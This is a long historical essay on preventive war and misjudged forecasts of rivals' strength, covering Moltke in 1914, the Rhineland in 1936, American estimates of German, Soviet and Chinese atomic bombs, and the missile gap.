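Historians agree that Moltke argued for preventive war. They disagree about whether this explains what the government did.

Fritz Fischer, whose 1961 book on German war aims started the modern dispute, held that Germany's leaders were seeking world power. He thought fear of Russia helped explain the war's timing, but not its aims, which he attributed to ambition. His later work emphasized a meeting on 8 December 1912 at which Moltke urged the Kaiser to fight soon. The admiral who recorded the meeting wrote that its result was practically nil, which weakens Fischer's reading. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that fear was the main motive. In his account, Bethmann Hollweg wanted a war with Russia before the balance of power turned against Germany, and managed the crisis so that Russia would appear to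 be the aggressor. Annika Mombauer's biography of Moltke supplies much of the evidence that the army was pressing for war, including the Saxon attaché's reports.

Levy is more cautious. In a 1990 article he concluded that Germany's leaders most wanted a local war in which Austria crushed Serbia. Their next choice was a continental war, then a negotiated peace, and last a world war that included Britain. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads responsibility among several governments, including those of Serbia, Austria, Russia and France. An article in *Military Strategy Magazine* raises a related objection, that the arms race resulted from governments trying to deter and intimidate one another, so the fear of falling behind was a symptom of that rivalry.

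Copeland and Levy disagree mainly about whether Bethmann Hollweg would have accepted a diplomatic success had one been available. On the night of 29 July, after London warned that it might not stay neutral, he pressed Vienna to halt in Belgrade and negotiate, as Levy's ranking predicts. Copeland treats this as a show for the record. That is possible, but an explanation that can dismiss evidence of restraint as show is hard to test. *The First World War*, a history of the Habsburg monarchy's war, likewise distinguishes Moltke's eagerness from the attitude of the political leadership.

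The forecast most plausibly made the chancellor willing to run a risk he would otherwise have avoided. If war with Russia was coming anyway and would be worse in 1917, backing Austria in July 1914 had two tolerable outcomes, since either Russia would back down or the war would come at the better time. Fear of Russia was not enough by itself, because the General Staff had wanted a war since 1912 and got one only after an assassination and with an ally bent on punishing Serbia. Once Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July, the main concern became a different, much shorter-term forecast. Schlieffen's plan depended on a head start in the west, so every day of Russian preparation mattered, and Moltke's demand to mobilise at once was closer to pre-emption than to preventive war.

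### The Rhineland, March 1936

After the war, the Treaty of Versailles barred German troops from the Rhineland, the strip of Germany bordering France and Belgium, and Germany accepted the ban again in the Locarno treaty of 1925. An undefended Rhineland let France threaten western Germany if Germany attacked Poland or Czechoslovakia. On 7 March 1936 Adolf Hitler sent in about 22,000 soldiers, who joined some 14,000 armed police. Only three battalions, perhaps 3,000 men, crossed the Rhine.

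The French general staff told ministers that Germany had 295,000 men in the zone, a total it reached by counting police, labour-service and Nazi party formations as troops. In a book reviewed by HistoryNet, the historian Joseph Maiolo describes a pattern of such errors, with bad intelligence leading Hitler's opponents to overestimate his rearmament. British leaders also exaggerated the threat from the German air force, which they imagined flattening London in the first days of a war.

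Britain built more ships in 1909 because the Admiralty overestimated how many Germany would have in three years, which made acting seem urgent. In 1936 France stayed at home because it overestimated how many soldiers Germany already had, which made acting seem harder. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, had no plan for a small expedition and said that expelling the Germans would need general mobilisation. He was advising a caretaker government, with an election seven weeks away and the franc under pressure.

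France asked Britain for support and got none. According to the French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told him that he could not commit England if there was even one chance in a hundred of war. Flandin wanted Britain to share the blame, so the wording may be unreliable. The reported rule is indefensible either way, because it rejects action over even a small risk of war and ignores the risk of waiting.

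### Why Britain preferred to wait

Baldwin's ministers may have had a better reason for not fighting than the one he gave. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?* (Ripsman and Levy, 2008) argues that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent a war. These leaders believed that the military balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis, and that British rearmament would shift it back by the end of the decade. On this account, appeasement was meant to delay the fight until then. In an earlier article, *The Preventive War that Never Happened* (2007), Ripsman and Levy found that French leaders were more willing to use force, but only with British help.

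Moltke wanted war soon in 1914 because he thought Germany was strong but would later be weak. British ministers in 1936 applied the same logic from the opposite position. They expected Britain to grow stronger, having judged it weak at the time, and so wanted war late or never. By that logic, they should have acted at once if they had known how few German soldiers could actually fight in March 1936.

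Not everyone accepts that ministers were so clear-eyed. Barros, Imlay and colleagues (2009) replied to the article in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. Buying time and hoping for peace call for the same policy for several years, so the policy alone cannot show which motive ministers had. Individual ministers probably had some of both. Memories of the last war, guilt about Versailles, distrust of the Soviet Union and the defence of a scattered empire also favoured that policy.

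The forecast that time favoured Britain was only half right. By the summer of 1940 Britain had radar and modern fighters that it had lacked in 1936, and they saved it from invasion. On land the delay helped Germany more. Germany fortified the Rhineland, absorbed Austria, took over Czechoslovakia's tanks and arms factories, and then defeated France in six weeks. Ferguson argues in *Pity of Peace* that Grey's successors in the 1930s did worse than Grey, who lacked an adequate army before 1914 but at least committed Britain to a coalition that was reasonably likely to win.

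### Whether force would have worked

The usual case for acting in 1936 starts with a remark by Hitler. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, recalled him saying that the 48 hours after the march into the Rhineland were the most nerve-racking of his life, and that he would have had to withdraw if the French had moved in. Hitler liked to dramatise his own nerve, and his forward units had orders to fight as they fell back, which is less of a collapse than the anecdote suggests. But Germany had brought back conscription only a year before, and France had a much larger trained army, so France could very probably have retaken the zone.

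It is much less certain that driving German troops out of the Rhineland in 1936 would have prevented the Second World War. Germany was making tanks and aircraft all over the country, and pushing a few battalions back over the Rhine would not have stopped production. Some writers suppose that the humiliation would have brought Hitler down, since several of his generals had been nervous about the march, but a foreign invasion could just as easily have rallied Germans behind him. France had tried something similar in 1923, when it occupied the Ruhr to enforce reparations. German workers went on strike, Britain disapproved, the franc fell, and French troops left two years later.

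Silverstone argues, in Levy's summary, that British leaders rejected force in 1936 partly because they thought it would not solve their security problem and would leave an unstable postwar order that few would think legitimate. Silverstone later wrote a book against the "false promise" of preventive war, and a review in The American Conservative noted how often American advocates of a forceful foreign policy draw the opposite lesson from the 1930s. Silverstone is persuasive about what ministers believed, but less persuasive that their belief settles whether they were right to reject force, because what followed was so terrible that even a modest chance of averting it would have been worth a great deal.

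The case for acting in 1936 looks much stronger in hindsight, as an example with invented numbers shows. Let a second world war be a loss of 100. Suppose a minister in 1936 thinks Hitler has a 0.3 chance of starting one, and that retaking the Rhineland would cut that risk by a fifth. The expected loss from such a war is then 30 without action and 24 with it, so acting is worthwhile only if the expected loss from acting itself is less than 6. If the expedition has one chance in ten of growing into a war half as bad as the one feared, that loss is 5 and the minister should go ahead, by a narrow margin. If the early war would be as bad as the later one, the loss is 10 and the minister should stay out. Someone who knows that Hitler will certainly start the war expects acting to prevent a loss of 20, and so would act in either case.

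### What anyone could have known in 1936

A minister in March 1936 had plenty of evidence about Hitler. In *Mein Kampf* he had demanded land in the east. Germany had left the League of Nations in October 1933, and in 1935 it announced an air force and conscription, both of which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. An official British committee had named Germany the "ultimate potential enemy" in February 1934.

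Hitler could also be seen as a nationalist who wanted only to undo the Treaty of Versailles. Everything he had done abroad undid some part of that treaty, which many people in Britain thought unfair, and the Rhineland was German territory. On the day his troops marched in, he offered France and Belgium a 25-year non-aggression pact and proposed to return to the League. A man who meant to conquer Europe would have taken the same steps up to that point. The evidence that Hitler wanted more than to undo Versailles came in March 1939, when he occupied Prague and took land he could not claim on grounds of nationality. By then, stopping him by force was much harder, because Germany had fortified the Rhineland and built a much larger army.

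A minister who thought the danger was real but unproven had options other than invading. Britain took one of them four days before German troops marched into the Rhineland, when it published a plan to rearm faster. Firm commitments to France and an early understanding with the Soviet Union would also have been useful whether or not Hitler was as dangerous as feared, so ministers could have pursued both without being certain.

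## Forecasts of a rival's atomic bomb, 1939 to 1964

In the 25 years after the discovery of nuclear fission, American officials had to forecast atomic bombs in Germany, the Soviet Union and China. They built their own bomb largely because they feared a German one, but Germany never came close to making one. They expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 but detected one in 1949. Some of them then wanted a war while the United States still had far more bombs. They correctly forecast that China would soon test a bomb, but the test did not bring the disaster that President John F. Kennedy had feared.

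### The race against Germany

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in Berlin in December 1938. According to The New York Review of Books, this gave Allied scientists good reason to worry that Germany was ahead. German interest in heavy water, a rare form of water useful for running a reactor, gave them another.

In the summer of 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. Their evidence about Germany was slight. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, whose father was a senior German diplomat, was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments. Roosevelt set up a small committee, which was about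 the right response to that evidence, and it began by spending $6,000.

In July 1941 the MAUD Committee, a group of British scientists, reported that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. They mentioned Germany's efforts to get heavy water. They also argued that the work would not be wasted if the war ended before the bomb was ready, because no country would want to be caught without such a weapon. That argument would hold whatever Britain learned about Germany's progress.

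In June 1942 Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants for what became the Manhattan Project. The same month, Germany decided against a comparable effort, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists he consulted thought a bomb would take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and Germany needed the labour and materials for other weapons. Their estimate was close to the time the Americans took. German scientists also had no sense of being in a race. Bernstein and Cassidy, who studied the physicists Britain interned in 1945, found that they believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima.

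The American decision of 1942 was still reasonable. A German monopoly on the bomb could have lost the Allies the war, so even a small chance of one justified a project that took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944. The Bulletin, which presents the project as a mistaken sprint, accepts that scientists were right to begin it, given how little they knew. Almost no one rechecked the forecast as the project grew, and that is harder to defend.

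### How secrecy kept the forecast from being checked

Secrecy began as a way to prevent a rival's bomb. In 1940 Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish their finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite themselves the following winter, got a discouraging result, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Fermi's paper might have corrected them, so withholding it may have delayed Germany considerably. In 1942, however, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one.

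Only a very small circle of the people paying for the bomb or building it could ask whether Germany was still trying to make one. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, let scientists know only what their own jobs required. Congress was no better informed. When Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, asked about the project's huge plants in 1943, the secretary of war asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did.

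British atomic scientists had learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). They apparently made no great effort to tell the Manhattan Project's scientists, and the Americans did not accept what they did hear. Fear of a German bomb was fading that year anyway as the German army retreated. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that many of the project's scientists had begun to worry instead about what would happen after the war.

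Groves did send a mission to find out, code-named Alsos, which followed the Allied armies across Europe. Its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, had not worked on the bomb, and Groves's staff told him only enough to question captured Germans without giving anything away. In Strasbourg in November 1944, the mission found the papers of Weizsäcker, whose presence in Berlin had worried Szilard and Einstein five years earlier. Goudsmit concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and no prospect of one soon. Groves wanted more proof and got it in April 1945, when the mission reached Haigerloch and took apart a small reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. Goudsmit later recalled telling an army officer that the United States would no longer need to use its own bomb, and the officer replying that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

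The physicist Joseph Rotblat, a Pole who worked at Los Alamos with the British team, did act on the news. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He had also begun to think that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans could hardly get there first. *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009) quotes him as saying that he stayed because he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb long before, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The security chief at Los Alamos made him promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not learn that the original purpose of their work had disappeared.

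Probably few would have followed him. Those he talked to wanted to see whether the calculations were right, hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war against Japan, or feared for their careers. By late 1944 the plants were running and Japan was still fighting, so a well-informed government might well have continued the project. But it would at least have had to make that decision openly, on those new grounds. In 1942 nobody had specified what evidence about Germany would be enough to stop or slow the project, and because of secrecy, few people could raise the question later.

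### The Soviet bomb

Groves made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. According to War on the Rocks, he expected it to need 20 years to build a bomb because he doubted that Soviet industry could give its scientists the support they needed. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" build one.

The Office of Reports and Estimates, the CIA's first analytical branch, produced the official forecast. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces how that forecast changed.

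| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950, "in the worst case" | None given |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | Doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| **Actual test** | **29 August 1949** | |

Steury remarks that the forecasts became more precise and less accurate with more analysis. The analysts repeated the 1953 date again three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. By then, more than three weeks had passed since the test, and American aircraft had already collected debris from it.

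The analysts' main assumption was that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the rich ore outside Soviet control, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet mines often produced ore with only 1 or 2 per cent. The two governments had also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium ore. Nobody had measured the effect of these measures, but the analysts assumed they were working, so they forecast a later date for a Soviet bomb and became more confident in their forecast.

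They also had evidence that it was failing. From December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for turning uranium ore into metal. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while all of American industry made three to five tons a year. Shipping papers showed that some of the calcium went to a Soviet uranium plant near Moscow. That much calcium could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that this pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, but dismissed the idea because they believed the Soviet Union did not have enough uranium to run them. Their figure for Soviet uranium came from prewar geological surveys, but by 1946 the Soviets were already mining new deposits in the Urals.

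Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers trusted geology more than spies' reports. The declassified July 1948 forecast, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, includes intelligence from spies that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. The analysts read this as a sign of delay, but it was weak evidence, since Stalin's impatience also meant that he cared a great deal about the bomb.

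The dates suggest that American experience offered a very good timetable for the Soviet programme, although Steury also concludes that it did not offer a valid one. The United States took 31 months to get from its first working reactor, in December 1942, to its first test. In June 1947 the analysts applied about the same interval to a Soviet reactor they assumed was just starting up, and arrived at January 1950. The first Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946, and the test came 32 months later. The analysts' worst case was only about four months late, and would have been almost exactly right if they had known when the reactor started. Their mistake was to set that case aside as remote and add three and a half years for a shortage of uranium.

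### Calls for war while the advantage lasted

From 1945 the United States had a temporary military advantage, as Moltke believed Germany had in 1914, and some people wanted to attack before it ended. The historian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American military planners, but that they were often cryptic about it because most Americans thought it wrong to strike first.

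After John von Neumann died in 1957, *Life* magazine reported that the mathematician, who had helped design the plutonium bomb, used to ask why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow rather than today, or at five o'clock rather than one. The remark is second-hand, but he told a Senate committee in 1955 that he was more militaristic than most people.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell's position is harder to determine. Between 1945 and 1948 he repeatedly urged the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. In November 1948 newspapers reported that he had told an audience at Westminster School that the choice was between war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, and submission. He complained that they had misrepresented him. In the 1950s he denied ever having supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview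 he admitted that he had and said he had forgotten. His defenders, such as the philosopher Ray Perkins, argue that he wanted a threat that would make war unnecessary. That is probably what he hoped for, but such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared for the other side to refuse, and at times Russell said he was.

In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test and two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews called for preventive war in a speech at the Boston naval shipyard. He said Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and should become "aggressors for peace". The administration disowned it. The speech angered Truman, according to Time's *The Administration Off to Ireland*, and the following year he made Matthews an ambassador. The air force suspended General Orvil Anderson,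 who ran its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week if ordered to.

Many members of the public liked the idea. *What Are We Waiting For*, a study of the controversy, shows that these supporters thought atomic bombs could win a war and did not know how many the country had. The Joint Chiefs of Staff knew the number and were less hopeful. In May 1949 a committee they had set up reported that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves defeat the Soviet Union.

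### The year of maximum danger

After the Soviet test, Truman ordered a review of strategy, led by Paul Nitze of the State Department. Truman received the resulting report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, in April 1950. It repeated the intelligence agencies' forecast that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 20 atomic bombs by mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. Nitze's group guessed that about half the bombs would reach their targets, and reasoned that 100 bombs would seriously damage the United States. They therefore called the day the Soviets would have 200 "a critical date", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. Officials came to call 1954 the year of maximum danger.

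The group considered preventive war and rejected it. It thought an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and Soviet troops would still be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia. Allies would doubt that the war was just, Americans would find the responsibility "morally corrosive", and it would be hard to build a decent international order afterwards. The first two reasons concern how much of the danger an attack would remove, and the rest concern the harm it would do. The group made an exception for pre-emption, meaning an attack to counter a Soviet blow "on its way or about to be delivered". It recommended a rapid arms buildup. American defence spending rose from about $13 billion to about $50 billion in three years, although the government would not have got the money without the Korean War.

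Their forecast of Soviet capability was fairly good. Estimates made after the Cold War put the Soviet stockpile at about 150 bombs in 1954 and 200 in 1955. But most Soviet bombers could have reached the United States only on a one-way flight, and the Americans had more than ten bombs for every Soviet one. The forecast of danger also rested on a guess about Soviet intentions. The National Security Council paper warned that the Soviets might be tempted to launch a surprise attack once it could destroy American atomic forces, so that two large arsenals would become "an incitement to war". No attack came in 1954 or later, but the American buildup may have prevented one, so the fear may have been justified.

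The Office of Net Assessment history says that preventive war against the Soviet Union was never seriously considered, mainly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars, but also because the diplomat George Kennan argued that Stalin was much less reckless than Hitler. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), disagrees, citing documents from the highest levels of government. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that if permanent readiness became too expensive, the country might have to consider whether its duty was to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviets had many hydrogen bombs. The army's chief of staff objected that this was contrary to American principles, and at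 the end of the year Eisenhower approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

Trachtenberg's evidence shows that serious people discussed an attack for five years, longer than would be likely if they had simply rejected it on moral grounds. It does not show that any president came close to ordering one. Eisenhower often thought through extreme options on paper, but he decided against an attack when he had to settle the policy.

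### Whether to attack China's nuclear sites

Kennedy was more alarmed by the prospect of a Chinese bomb than Truman had been by a Soviet one. An adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, told the head of the CIA in January 1963 that Kennedy found the prospect intolerable and thought the United States should be prepared to act. Bundy later called this "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified papers to show that the idea of acting against China's program went well beyond talk, and that Bundy had been the main person pursuing it.

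In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed ways of coercing China, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks and a single tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, who usually supported bombing, wrote in a covering note that using overt force was unrealistic. He thought China might retaliate and the war might spread, unless the Soviet Union agreed to help.

So Kennedy sought Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. On 10 June he said in a speech that the United States "will never start a war" (quoted in Bacevich, *Tailors to the Emperor*). Five weeks later he told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. He told Harriman that China would be more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, because the countries without them shouted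 loudest.

Kennedy's officials then explored other methods. On 31 July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the nuclear sites with conventional bombs. The plan, finished in December, needed so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack instead. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, came to Washington and offered commandos to raid the sites. Kennedy asked him whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. Kennedy did not want another failure like the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, but the two governments set up a joint group to study the raids.

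In the autumn of 1963 Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, became the first civilian official to analyse in detail what an attack would achieve. His study of what a Chinese bomb would mean, finished that October, concluded that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. The United States could hit China without being hit in return, and he argued that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry" (quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China*, 2017). He thought that China wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack on its own territory and would go on avoiding serious risks.

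In April 1964 he finished a second, top secret study of the attack itself. He wrote that an attack would have real advantages because it would remove India's most immediate reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not know where all the sites were. Destroying the known ones would gain four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt them underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He preferred to reserve the option in case China attacked a neighbour.

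Nobody in this debate doubted that China would get the bomb. Robert Johnson argued that grave harm was less likely to follow than others assumed, that an attack would remove less of the danger, and that attacking would have worse consequences. Bundy and a colleague complained that a summary of his views "defused the issue too much". George Rathjens of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency later objected that losing two or three big cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China, which is a fair point against any argument that relies on the asymmetry between the two countries.

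### Right about the test, wrong about the plutonium

In July 1963 a Special National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies, forecast that China would test an atomic bomb in early 1964 at the earliest, and in late 1964 or 1965 if it met normal difficulties. China tested one on 16 October 1964, within the forecast period, although the estimate rested on a false belief about how China was making the bomb.

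China enriched the uranium for its first bomb at a plant in Lanzhou. Analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, as the first American and Soviet bombs had, and that the plutonium was coming from a reactor at Baotou. Baotou had no such reactor and instead made uranium compounds for the Lanzhou plant. American officials thought that the plant was less than half the size it needed to be. It produced its first satisfactory bomb-grade uranium in January 1964, but later that year Robert Johnson was still calling it "incomplete and possibly incompleteable".

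The mistake made the next forecast wrong. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed a tower and instruments at Lop Nur, in the western desert, and analysts judged that the site could be ready for a test within two months. But they expected no test before the end of the year, because Baotou could not have made enough plutonium. Allen Whiting, the State Department's China specialist, thought this was absurd. He doubted that China would put up a tower without a bomb to put on it, and an agent had reported that the Chinese premier said the test would come in October. As with the calcium from Bitterfeld, analysts had seen signs of what a rival was doing but discounted them because of a theory about what materials it had. On 15 October the CIA's scientists conceded that a test could come at any time, and predicted one within six to eight months. China tested a bomb the next day, and debris showed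 that it contained uranium.

The same error could have ruined an attack. Kennedy discussed a commando raid on Baotou, but by the time Robert Johnson completed his second study, Lanzhou was already producing bomb-grade uranium. A raid on Baotou alone would probably not have prevented the first test, though destroying both sites would still have slowed production of later bombs.

### What the Chinese bomb changed

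| What officials feared | What followed |
|---|---|
| China would take greater military risks | On the day of the test China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not go on the offensive against its neighbours |
| Asian countries would turn from Washington to Beijing | Reactions were restrained, with some pride in an Asian achievement and real alarm in Taiwan |
| Nuclear weapons would spread through Asia | India tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998; Japan built none |
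| China would be able to hit the United States from submarines within a few years (US naval intelligence, 1965) | China first launched a missile from a submarine in the early 1980s |

China's deployment of troops to help North Vietnam from 1965 and its border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969 are poor evidence that the bomb made it bolder, because it had already fought the United States itself in Korea without one.

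The fear that nuclear weapons would spread came closest to the truth. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and the Chinese test strengthened the Indians who wanted a bomb. Pakistan then wanted one because India had tested. A strike that delayed China by five years might have delayed this sequence too, which is the best argument for an attack but not a strong one. China would have rebuilt its programme and resented the attack, and India would have faced much the same threat from China in 1970. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good, and that few people would now dispute this.

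### Whether restraint was luck

A declassified record of a meeting on 15 September 1964 shows that President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers preferred to let China's nuclear test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and that he agreed. Robert Johnson's work, which the title of The Diplomat's article credits for this decision, certainly helped. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, liked it and sent the president a short summary. But Kennedy probably never saw the first study, and no record shows that President Johnson read either study in full.

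Burr and Richelson's evidence supports a good argument that luck played a large part in the outcome, though they do not attribute it to luck themselves. Kennedy wanted to act before anyone had given him a proper analysis of the consequences. Four days before Kennedy's assassination, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs circulated a paper on unconventional warfare against the Chinese programme. Kennedy's successor was more cautious about China and was running for election as the peace candidate. Most tellingly, on 15 September the advisers who rejected a unilateral attack also agreed to ask the Soviet Union about "a possible agreement to cooperate in preventive military action". Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it was of no importance to the Soviet Union or the United States.

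The historian Lawrence Freedman, however, doubts that Kennedy was really pressing for a strike, and Kennedy did ask sceptical questions whenever someone showed him a definite plan. The Joint Chiefs told him that attacking alone was unrealistic. An American attack without Soviet help was therefore probably never very likely, as much because of sound advice as chance. A joint attack, by contrast, depended on Khrushchev, who refused for a reason unrelated to American analysis. He did not want other communists to learn that he had plotted with the United States against China.

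In August 1969, with Soviet and Chinese troops fighting on the border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites itself. By then Richard Nixon was president, and he had decided that China's nuclear weapons were a reason to improve relations with it.

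## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1958 the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by 1961 or 1962. These rockets could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four on launchers. The agencies had earlier made the opposite error, expecting the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. The supposed Soviet lead in missiles, known as the missile gap, became an issue in the very close presidential election of 1960. The United States responded with an arms buildup that continued after the gap had disappeared.

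### From bombers to missiles

The scare about missiles grew out of an earlier one about bombers. At an air show over Moscow in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and in 1956 the intelligence agencies predicted 500 bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then worked out from tail numbers in photographs that the factory made Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The journalist Fred Kaplan tells this story in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA booklet on the missile gap. Some analysts later suspected that the same planes had flown past twice at the air show.

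The two sides were still arguing when the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket in October to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Ryan and Keeley's *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, President Eisenhower cared about the satellite as evidence of Soviet progress towards a long-range missile attack. His staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, recalled that the satellite itself did not worry him. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence then replaced "bombers" with "ICBMs" in its forecast and kept the number 500. Kaplan cites no document for this, but there is no better source for the number in the agencies' papers.

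In November 1957 a committee of outside experts, named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither, warned Eisenhower that Soviet missiles would soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Paul Nitze, who had led the strategy review of 1950, helped write the report. The report was secret, but its main points soon reached the newspapers. The committee accepted the intelligence forecasts and had no way of knowing how little evidence supported them.

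### The forecasts and the count

The table compares the agencies' forecasts with the number of launchers that CIA analysts later established. The 1957 and 1958 forecasts are for missiles, and the later ones are for launchers. A dash means there was no separate figure.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1961 | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 | Army and Navy, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
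| December 1957 | 500 some time between mid-1960 and mid-1962 | – | – | – |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, then 500 in 1961 or at the latest 1962 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 640 | – |
| August 1960 | About 50 to 200, depending on the agency | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | About 250 | – |
| **Actual number** | **4** | **91** | | |

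The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at 10 to 25. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, that the estimate counted exactly four, but that figure comes from later analysis. Weapons and Warfare places the four at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and quotes Khrushchev's later admission that this type of missile was "only a symbolic counterthreat".

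### From what industry could build to what it would build

In the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), written two months after Sputnik, the agencies admitted that they did not know which factories were making ICBMs and had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to make them in quantity. They instead examined whether Soviet industry could produce 500 missiles, a number they said they had chosen arbitrarily. They assumed that production would rise from six or seven missiles a month to 40 in about a year. They estimated that the launching sites would cost between $2.2 billion and $3.5 billion, depending on the type, and concluded that the Soviet economy could afford any of the types they considered.

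The agencies repeated the warning the following August in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. In a footnote they explained that 100 and 500 were measures of Soviet capacity and did not represent "probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". But readers had some reason to treat 500 as a forecast, because on the same page the agencies said they believed that Soviet planners wanted a sizeable force at the earliest practicable date. If the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles by 1961 and wanted a large force as soon as possible, it would probably have about 500. The agencies had some evidence about Soviet industry, but had mostly guessed what Soviet leaders wanted.

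By early 1960, US intelligence analysts had a better method. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, also published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, tried to estimate what the Soviet Union would probably deploy. It concluded that the Soviet Union was not running a crash programme, since it was testing ICBMs at a deliberate pace. The analysts also began to estimate the number of launchers, because a launching site takes longer to set up than a missile takes to make. But they had found no sites, so they still based their numbers on factory output, assuming one plant for the low end of their range and two for the high end.

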